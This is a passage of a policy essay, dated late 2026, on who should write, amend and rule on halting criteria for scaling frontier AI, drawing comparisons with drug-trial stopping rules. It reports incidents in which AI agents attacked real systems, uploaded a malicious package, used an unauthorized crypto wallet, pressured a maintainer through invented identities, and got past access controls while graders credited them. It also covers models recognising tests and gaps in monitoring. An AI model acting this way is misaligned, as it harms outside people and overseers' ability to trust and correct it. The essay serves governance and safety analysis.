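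Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. It revised this view on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Investigators reran the model from various points in the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favored finishing the task. A reviewer who had excused the incidents in July because of what the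 models said they believed would have had to correct that ruling six weeks later.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. On July 28, security staff noticed unusual data transfers and stopped every run within an hour. The discovery was partly luck, because staff were relying on general security monitoring and nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI is now auditing past tests for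 similar behavior it may have missed.

OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most had occurred in May or June and that OpenAI hadn't discovered or disclosed them until months later. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that testers hadn't given it and used the money to complete its task.

| Event | When it happened | When the organization found it | When it became public |
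|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September 9 |
| Three break-ins by other Claude models | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Cryptocurrency payment by an OpenAI model | June 26 | September | October |
| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's test | July 25–28 | July 28 | August 4 |

Outsiders may learn of an event later than the company does. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers published an account in September after finding roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. Judgments about capability can also come late. On November 5, METR published its view that Anthropic's models of July 15, sixteen weeks earlier,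 had plausibly crossed the research threshold.

Many more events may still need review. On September 26, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number probably makes the problem sound worse than it is, because it includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff were trying to make models misbehave, and most of the incidents aren't known to have caused harm outside the companies. But a team that could judge 200 incidents a day would need five months to review 30,000. The team should start with cases in which an agent reached an outside system, because a single such case can be enough to halt scaling.

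The backlog also leaves out events that nobody has flagged. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection based mostly on public reports, cautions that companies may have failed to catch or report much more severe incidents.

A discovery at one company is a good reason for others to search. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) reports that a misconfigured test environment at the Israeli company Irregular, which had run the tests for Anthropic, also affected models from OpenAI and Meta. METR (2026) also checked its past evaluations and reported in a security update at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

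### Models that recognize a test

Anthropic's tests before release hadn't shown that its models might behave this badly. One reason is that the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since added one.

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave well as a result, so testers can miss a harmful behavior even when they test for it. This is a harder problem, and one that doesn't arise with toxins.

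Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this concern. OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) reports that advanced models can hide their goals and adapt to avoid detection during safety tests. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report raised the possibility that the model's awareness of being evaluated had weakened the evidence about it. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the PyPI incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

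None of this proves that a particular model hid a dangerous tendency in order to pass a test. Anthropic's incidents involved something like the opposite mistake, since its models attacked real systems while mostly describing them as simulated.

Anthropic also encountered test recognition when it rebuilt the PyPI scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were willing about 30 percent of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They may have been treating it as a harmless exercise, or they may have had the same harmful tendency as Mythos 5. Anthropic can't easily tell which from a simulation.

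Monitoring has gaps too. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. But logs that show a model breaking into a real system are much better evidence than a clean test result, even if they go unread for seven months.

### Reopening earlier clearances

The draft criterion therefore needs a clause for late discoveries:

An event counts no matter when it is discovered. Its discovery reopens the clearance of the model involved and of every model the developer has built since.

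A clearance here is the decision that a model is safe enough to use and build on. If it is reopened, the developer has to justify that decision again in light of the event. The assessment period still determines how long the developer waits before the next step, but no longer limits which events count. The European task force recommended a similar approach for drugs.

The clause includes later models because they can inherit faults through the training data, environments and automated graders that developers reuse. Patients on a higher dose inherit nothing from the patients before them. If a grader overlooks cheating, training rewards the cheating and makes it more likely. Forlini reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects this contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. In one of the cases OpenAI disclosed in October, an agent got around the access controls on a government website,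 and the automated grader marked some of its responses correct.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of how far such habits can spread. The company trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The model misbehaved less before this training. So an event that nobody noticed in January could be a sign of a training flaw that also affects the model a developer is finishing in August.

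Anthropic has also shown that a developer can sometimes undo the damage. In February it saw signs of cheating during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. Going back loses little work when someone notices the problem within days, but it would lose far more after seven months and several new models, which is a good reason to read logs promptly.

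One objection is that no clearance would ever be final. Companies couldn't plan with confidence, and customers would depend on models that might come into question whenever someone found a problem in an old log. The event might also be weak evidence about the newest model. Anthropic found that the biased reasoning behind the PyPI incident had generally declined across its released models, so a developer could spend weeks investigating a fault that it had already mostly fixed.

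These drawbacks are real, but medicine accepts similar ones. In April 2014 the FDA approved ceritinib, a lung cancer drug, at 750 milligrams a day, although 38 percent of patients had needed a lower dose because of severe or persistent stomach and bowel problems. As Ratain describes, the agency required a further trial to find out whether a lower dose taken with food would work as well, and the drug stayed approved during that time. A developer could likewise keep a model in use while checking for the fault, if the fault is unlikely to cause serious harm in the meantime.

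Reopening can also be limited to checking whether the developer's later models share the fault that the event revealed, without repeating every other safety test. This might take only days if the fault is old and the newer model has a long, well-examined record of real use. A fixed time limit, such as ignoring events more than a year old, would give companies more certainty, but it would also reward them for reviewing their logs slowly.

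A more troubling objection is that the clause penalizes developers for searching their logs. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and had to explain what it found, while a company that never searched would have nothing to reopen. The time-to-event weights suggest fixing this by treating unread logs like unfinished observation. If a developer completes 10,000 independent runs with no known escapes, but its review would catch only 60 percent of escapes, it should get credit for 6,000 runs. That raises the upper limit on the escape rate from 3 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. A developer that deletes its logs unread should get no credit, and therefore no clearance.

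## Who writes the halting criteria, and who can change them

The draft criterion now requires a developer to count an event found in an old log, but it doesn't stop the developer from rewriting the criterion after finding the event. In a drug trial, the sponsor (the company or institution running the trial) would need other people's agreement to make such a change.

### Approving and amending a trial protocol

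The sponsor drafts the protocol, including the definition of a DLT. It knows the drug best, but it also gains the most from a lenient definition, so outsiders review the protocol before anyone takes a dose. In the United States, the sponsor sends the protocol to the FDA and waits 30 days, during which the FDA can put the trial on hold. An ethics committee must also approve it. In the European Union, each country where the trial will run must authorize it after scientific and ethical review.

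In its guideline on first-in-human trials, the European Medicines Agency asks sponsors for unambiguous stopping rules. The agency revised the guideline in 2017, after a trial in Rennes, France, killed one healthy volunteer and put five others in the hospital. Under the guideline, dosing in trials with healthy volunteers should stop after one serious reaction that is at least possibly related to the drug, or after two severe but non-serious ones in the same group. Sponsors can leave some choices open, such as the size of a later dose step, if the protocol states the limits.

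Under the US rules, a sponsor that wants to change a phase I protocol in a way that significantly affects patients' safety must first submit the change to the FDA and get the ethics committee's approval. If the change removes an immediate hazard, the sponsor can make it at once and notify both afterward. European law has a similar exception for urgent safety measures. Sponsors can therefore tighten halting criteria immediately when patients are in immediate danger, but they need approval to loosen them.

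In a quarter of the trials that Le Tourneau, Razak and colleagues reviewed, the sponsor's final definition of a DLT differed from its initial one. A change doesn't necessarily mean that the investigators were cheating. The investigators testing SOR-C13, for example, dropped most grade 2 harms from their definition with the regulators' agreement. The finding suggests that even experienced investigators often can't settle the definition on the first try. AI developers have far less experience with halting events and should expect to revise their definitions more often.

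### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

AI developers write, approve and amend their own criteria. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. Nobody outside the company has to agree, but Anthropic publishes each version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect.

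In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how the exceptions to this commitment grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

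Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic now separates the plans it will carry out whatever its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. For example, security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model is now only a recommendation. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards and could relax them if competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place.

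Anthropic publishes some goals that it describes as nonbinding, but these can still lead to completed work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished building an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of target.

Anthropic then amended the new policy four times in less than five months:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
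|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Narrows the research threshold; guarantees the full risk report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

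Version 3.4 appears to have been still current in mid-November, when Zinner cited it.

Most of these amendments are harmless or improve the policy, but the July change to the research threshold shows how much can depend on wording. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that the threshold is meant for detecting the start of runaway improvement, and a steady trend isn't that. This is sensible, but according to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2. With a gap that small, whoever defines normal progress largely decides whether the threshold is met. In November, Anthropic declared it met anyway, which is some evidence that it hadn't narrowed the definition to avoid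 doing so.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI also keeps these decisions inside the company. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's top leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The framework's April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

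On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Most of the text dated from December 2023 and, by Constantin's account, no longer fit the systems the company was building. Before the new text was ready, OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitor checks a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that models process, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20 percent to the computing cost.

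OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten framework by early December. It was still working on a framework for safety cases in late September, and in November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release.

On September 1, two weeks after announcing a rewrite of its framework, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity under the existing version. Astra was the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI was right to rate the model before changing the rules. If it had moved the threshold first and then cleared Astra, outsiders couldn't have known whether the model was safe enough or the rule had become easier to satisfy.

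### Reasons to let developers revise

Developers have good reasons to change their rules. Their thresholds have proved ambiguous, as Anthropic found in biology, and developers keep learning. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also concluded that an early threshold, for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help, didn't justify the stricter safeguards it was supposed to trigger.

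Fixed rules can even put a developer in breach for improving its tests. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had completed some evaluations three days late, partly because its staff were improving them. It had also replaced a specified autonomy test with one it considered better, which arguably broke the policy. A developer should be able to change rules that hinder such improvements.

Anthropic's more important argument is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses the ability to do useful safety research. The total risk might then rise. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. In explaining version 3.0, Anthropic cited RAND's finding that the highest security standard it had defined was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

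The competition argument may justify refusing to promise an indefinite pause, but it can't justify refusing to promise a brief one. A developer that stops for two weeks to investigate an escape doesn't lose the industry to its competitors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has managed a longer delay, putting off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

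Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Crossing a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop, which gave it a reason not to admit that it had crossed one. Any rule with consequences creates the same incentive, including the draft criterion. Removing the consequences would make it easier to be honest, but drug trials deal with the same temptation by keeping the consequences and having outsiders check the findings.

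### Changing a rule as it begins to bind

Critics argue that if a developer can revise a threshold whenever a model gets close to it, the threshold never constrains anything. The timing of some of Anthropic's changes supports this criticism.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards, so that its security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It first put ASL-3 into effect that month. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed both the threshold and the requirement.

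Anthropic justified the first change by arguing that the main danger of misuse came from jailbreaks available to many users, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. In the second case, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and version 3.0 introduced regular risk reports. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, since people examine a rule most closely, and so find its faults, when it is about to apply to them. But outsiders can't easily tell an honest correction from a convenient one, and the people making it may not be able to either.

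Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself more tightly. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

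They still ended up fairly positive about the change after a negative first reaction. They thought Anthropic could keep the commitment and actually pause, keep it and use the exception for lax competitors, or drop it openly and offer more transparency. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that admitting high risk in a report would never alarm the public as much as a pause.

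Honesty is better than a promise that nobody intends to keep, but Anthropic had a fourth option. It could have kept both the commitment and the exception, and let an outsider decide when the exception applied. It could still have kept up with reckless competitors, as long as it could convince the outsider that they were reckless.

### Regulators and the bills in Congress

A regulator could bind every developer at once, which would answer most of the competition argument. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

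In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, measures to pace the most advanced AI, and a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. Anthropic is already trying a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a pause of 60 to 90 days.

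Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. The wait is short, at less than a quarter of what Amodei would impose on everyone. We would expect this difference if competition limits how strict a company will be with itself, so it strengthens the case for a law.

Existing law lets developers write their own halting criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can change the framework at any time, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

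*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
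- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The power to block a model resembles the FDA's power to put a trial on hold, but someone would still have to decide which events justify using it. Approval before release is also a late check on scaling, because the developer has already trained the model by then. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth would affect scaling directly, but most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months.

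A regulator could review the halting criteria without writing them. For each new drug, the sponsor writes the DLT definition and the FDA reviews it. The FDA would probably write the definition badly, since it knows less about the drug than the sponsor does.

### Standards bodies, evaluators and industry agreements

In medicine, the National Cancer Institute maintains the severity scale, and each sponsor chooses which grades count as dose-limiting in its own trial. For AI, a standards body could write a common severity scale and let developers propose their own thresholds. A common scale would be useful even without a law, because it would make incident reports from different companies comparable. However, agreeing on a standard can take years, and many of the experts writing it would come from the companies it covers.

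Independent evaluators such as METR could work faster. They have seen incidents at more than one company and know the models well. But they are few and depend on developers for access. Anthropic tries to limit the conflict of interest by excluding reviewers with a financial stake in the company and avoiding those whose success depends entirely on working with it and similar companies. An evaluator that wrote a criterion would also be a poor choice to judge events under it, because it would have a reason to defend its own wording.

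Developers could instead agree on rules among themselves. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes one plan, in which companies would limit how far their systems can exceed human abilities. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit. It hasn't proposed an exact limit or explained how a developer would pass the check.

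An agreement like this could take effect sooner than a law and would reduce each company's fear of falling behind. But perplexity, like computing power, is closer to measuring the dose than the harm, so the companies would still need a list of halting events. They could also loosen the rules together, and a developer that never signed could ignore them. OpenAI wants to combine agreements among companies with government action.

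The clinical arrangement still looks best for AI. Developers should draft the criteria, because they understand their systems, and someone with no stake in the result should have to approve them.

### Fixing the version for each training run

The draft criterion can adopt part of this arrangement without waiting for a regulator:

> The version of this criterion in force when a training run begins governs that run and the model it produces. The developer may tighten the criterion at any time, including for runs under way. It may loosen the criterion only for later runs, and only with written consent from a named body outside the company.

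Fixing the policy version also settles which rule applies when a problem is discovered late. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a break-in in January that was discovered in August, and Anthropic published five versions of its policy in between. Under the clause, reviewers would use the version from the start of that model's training, plus any later tightening, and nobody could choose a more convenient one.

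Developers will often describe a loosening as a clarification, sometimes sincerely. A practical test is to keep a file of real and invented incidents and apply both versions of the rule to each. If any incident would halt scaling under the old version but not the new one, the change is a loosening, even if it also makes the rule stricter elsewhere. Anthropic's July amendment would probably have needed consent if the threshold it changed had been a halting criterion, because it excluded a case that the earlier wording arguably covered. An outside body might well have agreed to it within days.

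A developer could try to get around the clause by stopping a run and restarting it under a looser version. A restart from a saved copy of the model should therefore count as the same run.

A more serious weakness of the clause is that it gives developers a reason to write a lenient criterion at the start, because they know they can't easily loosen it later. Drug sponsors are less able to do this because regulators also review the first version. Until AI developers face a similar review, they could at least ask the outside body to publish its opinion of their first version, which would make a very lenient criterion embarrassing.

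An outside body with no role in running Anthropic would be more convincing than the company's trust, which is part of its own governance and chooses some of its directors. Anthropic already consults the trust about changes, though, and could give it a veto over loosening the criteria with only a small amendment.

If competitors do race ahead without safeguards, the developer can take its evidence to that body and ask for a looser rule. The body should have to answer within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, so that it can't block a reasonable change by ignoring it. Under the FDA's 30-day rule, silence counts as permission, but for a request to loosen a halting criterion, it should count as refusal. Otherwise, an overworked reviewer could let a dangerous change through without reading it.

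## Who rules on a doubtful event, and what happens meanwhile

Even if nobody can quietly loosen the criterion for halting, someone has to decide whether a doubtful event meets it. Trial designers call this adjudication. Suppose an agent connected to another company's server, the log of what it did there is missing, and the training team blames a scheduling script. A ruling may take days, and the developer has to decide whether to keep training in the meantime.

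### Who rules in a drug trial

The investigator, usually the patient's doctor, first grades the harm and judges its cause. A dose-escalation committee then reviews the whole group of patients and decides whether the next group gets a higher dose. Its members are usually the investigators and the sponsor's medical staff, who know the drug well and mostly want it to succeed. Some trials add an independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians who don't work for the sponsor. In the Fabry trial, an independent committee confirmed the two DLTs that led to the pause.

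Independent committees are most common in large late-stage trials, where they check the results several times during the trial, which raises the risk of a false alarm. If a drug has no effect and the committee applies the usual 5 percent significance test five times, it has about a 14 percent chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once. Statisticians therefore set stopping boundaries, which are much stricter for the early checks. One common boundary requires a difference so large that chance would produce it less than once in a thousand trials. The committee doesn't have to recommend stopping when the results reach the boundary, and it can recommend stopping for harm well before they do. It also considers how good the data are and what patients would lose.

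Phase I trials often have no independent committee to judge safety. Bird, Bailey and colleagues note in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474* that the people who judge safety in these trials don't have to be independent of the company.

### The sixth dose in Rennes

They describe the trial in Rennes that led Europe to revise its guideline. Biotrial, a company that runs trials for drugmakers, was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug for pain and mood disorders, for the Portuguese company Bial. Each group had eight healthy volunteers, six on the drug and two on placebo. Four groups had taken daily doses of 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 milligrams, and a fifth group started on 50 milligrams on January 6, 2016.

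The trial had already produced one doubtful event at 10 milligrams, when two volunteers each had blurred or double vision twice. A safety committee from the two companies judged this unrelated to the drug and allowed the increase to 20 milligrams. Bird and colleagues cite a report in *Le Figaro* that brain scans later showed one of the two volunteers had suffered a stroke, possibly around the time of the trial.

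On January 10, the fifth day at 50 milligrams, a volunteer developed blurred vision, a severe headache and slurred speech. Biotrial's duty doctor sent him to the hospital and asked whether the drug might be responsible. At about eight the next morning, staff gave the other volunteers their sixth dose. By late morning the first man was in a coma. Two more fell ill that day, and the companies suspended dosing. By January 13 all six volunteers on the drug were in the hospital, one of them only as a precaution. The first man died on January 17. Nobody can say how much the sixth dose added to the harm, because another volunteer already had symptoms the day before, but waiting a day would have hardly affected the trial.

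The protocol's stopping rules didn't require anyone to wait. They were only a guideline for increasing the dose, and didn't cover further doses at the same level. They advised against an increase if at least four volunteers in a group had the same kind of severe drug-related reaction, or if at least six had significant drug-related changes in laboratory results, vital signs or heart tracings. Only six people in each group were taking the drug, so three of them could have had severe reactions without meeting that threshold. The protocol also called for staff to stagger doses by 24 hours if there were safety concerns. They never did, and Bird and colleagues infer that the committee had no such concerns.

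On January 15, IGAS, the French government's social affairs inspectorate, assigned two inspectors to the case. Medical Xpress' *'Major shortcomings' in French drug trial death lab* (2016) reported their first finding, that the laboratory hadn't stayed sufficiently informed about the first volunteer's condition. Their final report also criticized the companies for not notifying the authorities until January 14 and for failing to monitor the volunteers more closely after the halt, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Biotrial criticised over fatal Phase I study by France's social affairs inspectorate* (2016). Biotrial denied wrongdoing and said it was shocked by the conclusions. According to Clinical Trials Arena, the French medicines agency concluded that the drug itself was most likely the cause.

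The duty doctor asked the right question the evening before the sixth dose, but no rule required anyone to delay that dose until the question was answered. AI developers who write a halting criterion can supply such a rule in at least four ways.

### Counting the event unless someone rules it out

A developer can apply stricter safeguards until evidence shows they aren't needed. Anthropic did this for the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that Anthropic couldn't yet confirm was far enough below one. Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, but it activated them and reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

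Besides classifiers, the safeguards included more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. A large model's weights take up so much space that a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives the security team a chance to notice.

Handling doubt this way makes good sense when the precautions are a small burden. Anthropic still released Opus 4, and it got practice with the safeguards before it was sure it needed them. It accepted a moderate rise in computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests, which was a small loss if the model turned out to be harmless.

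A halt is much more disruptive, and some doubts are never resolved. Anthropic's biology tests can no longer rule out a serious risk, so a developer that halted whenever it couldn't rule one out might never resume. Doubts about an event are usually easier to resolve, because investigators can recover logs, ask the server's owner what happened, and check which program issued a command. Assuming the worst for a few days is therefore a reasonable response to a possible escape, though a poor one to an inconclusive capability test.

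### Making the developer argue its case

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines put more of the burden on the developer, because they call for safety documentation before training continues, even if nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unforeseen complexity.

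卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for training runs, which the company is still putting into practice. The training team first makes a safety case, explaining how it has trained the model to behave and how it contains and monitors the model. Another staff member then writes a dissent report, pointing out flaws in the safety case and assessing the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also be ready to pause all related runs at once if someone finds a new problem, such as a security flaw, that could invalidate the safety case.

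The individual vetoes make it less likely that a dangerous run is approved, but more likely that a safe one is blocked. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 20 percent chance of misjudging a run. By majority vote, they would approve a dangerous run about 10 percent of the time. If each has a veto, a dangerous run is approved only when all three miss the danger, which happens less than 1 percent of the time. But they would also block 49 percent of safe runs, compared with about 10 percent by majority vote. Executives who blocked half of all safe runs would probably start using their vetoes less. They also work for the same company and read the same documents, so they are likely to miss the same things.

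Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, and argue that they could help both companies and governments regulate AI. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, the researcher Joshua Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Someone who has to write out the whole argument is more likely to notice, for example, that a failure too rare to appear in tests can still appear in wide use. The same discussion includes a warning that people who set out to argue that a system is safe may end up rationalizing a decision they have already made.

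### Westover's case against relying on safety cases

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticizes a plan in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it fails to do so. One of the two main objections is that halting at that point may be too late. Westover compares the plan to driving toward a cliff and intending to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. Westover adds that someone could steal a dangerous model, or the recipe for one, before the company deployed anything, and that other companies and countries will find a promise to stop later harder to believe than a costly delay now.

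The other objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Safety cases will therefore rest on unprincipled judgments, and companies will be under heavy pressure to continue. Westover expects companies to keep taking dangerous risks, but now with approval. Auditors might also favor some companies over others, since nobody could write a clear standard for them to apply.

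A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how hard it is to make such a case. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and they want to get that below 1 percent. The odds have to fall from 1:4 to 1:99, so they need evidence about 25 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Suppose also that a safe model always passes a certain kind of test. If a dangerous model passes half the time, five independent passes are enough, because 2⁵ = 32. If it usually recognizes the test and passes 90 percent of the time, the reviewers need 31. Even 31 would probably not be enough in practice, because a model that recognizes one test is likely to recognize the others.

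OpenAI's version partly answers the objection about timing, because it applies before training continues as well as before release. It also covers the security of the systems used to train the model, though that security may not be enough to keep out a foreign government.

The objection about judgment is harder to answer. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want to put safety cases for AI on firmer foundations by drawing on industries that have long used them. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that the methods carry over so easily. Safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system, then usually argue that it is safe when used as intended under stated conditions. Long argues that anyone who tries this with advanced AI soon runs into unsolved scientific questions. For example, an agent that escapes has left the conditions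 that the argument covered.

Westover is probably right that nobody can yet show that a highly capable model is safe. But people ruling on an event only have to decide whether an agent used its access to a particular server and whether something other than the model issued the command. Commercial pressure will affect these rulings too, but outsiders can check them against records, which they can't do with a general judgment that a model is safe.

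### Judgment and fixed schedules

A third way to handle doubt is to let responsible people weigh all the evidence without a formal test. In Westover's ideal, a competent team would decide at every moment how much AI research was worth doing, and what kind. The team could consider security, competitors' behavior, and a vague pattern of small incidents that would never meet a written criterion.

But Westover also thinks that companies couldn't agree on such an arrangement and lawmakers couldn't write it into law. It's hard for anyone to tell whether the team has decided well. METR (2026) encountered this problem in its *Independent Assessment* of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The safety committee in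 the French trial also used its judgment when it dismissed the double vision.

The fourth way is to slow down on a fixed schedule, whatever the evidence about a particular model. Westover suggests several versions as a stopgap:

- Companies couldn't use any model for AI research until six months after they had made it.
- Companies couldn't use models made after January 2026 for AI research at all.
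- A cap would limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, perhaps to 10 percent of the level at the end of 2026, or to zero.

The great advantage of a schedule is that a regulator can enforce it by checking a model's age, without first establishing whether the model is dangerous. A company can't avoid a fixed date by arguing that its model is safe. Companies can also begin voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it postponed training its next model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the delay to safety and security concerns.

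A schedule, though, delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one, and when the six months are over, a developer may continue even if its agents broke into a bank in the fifth month. Westover argues that the evidence already justifies slowing everyone down, and that the United States can use its lead of several months over China to do so. Readers who doubt either claim will find a schedule less attractive than a rule that depends on what happens.

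In drug trials, every group waits out a scheduled assessment period, even if all the patients feel fine, and a committee then rules on whatever happened during it. A halting criterion for an AI system can also combine methods by treating a doubtful event as real for a few days, leaving the ruling to people, and requiring a written argument, much narrower than a full safety case, before work restarts.

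### Who can see the evidence

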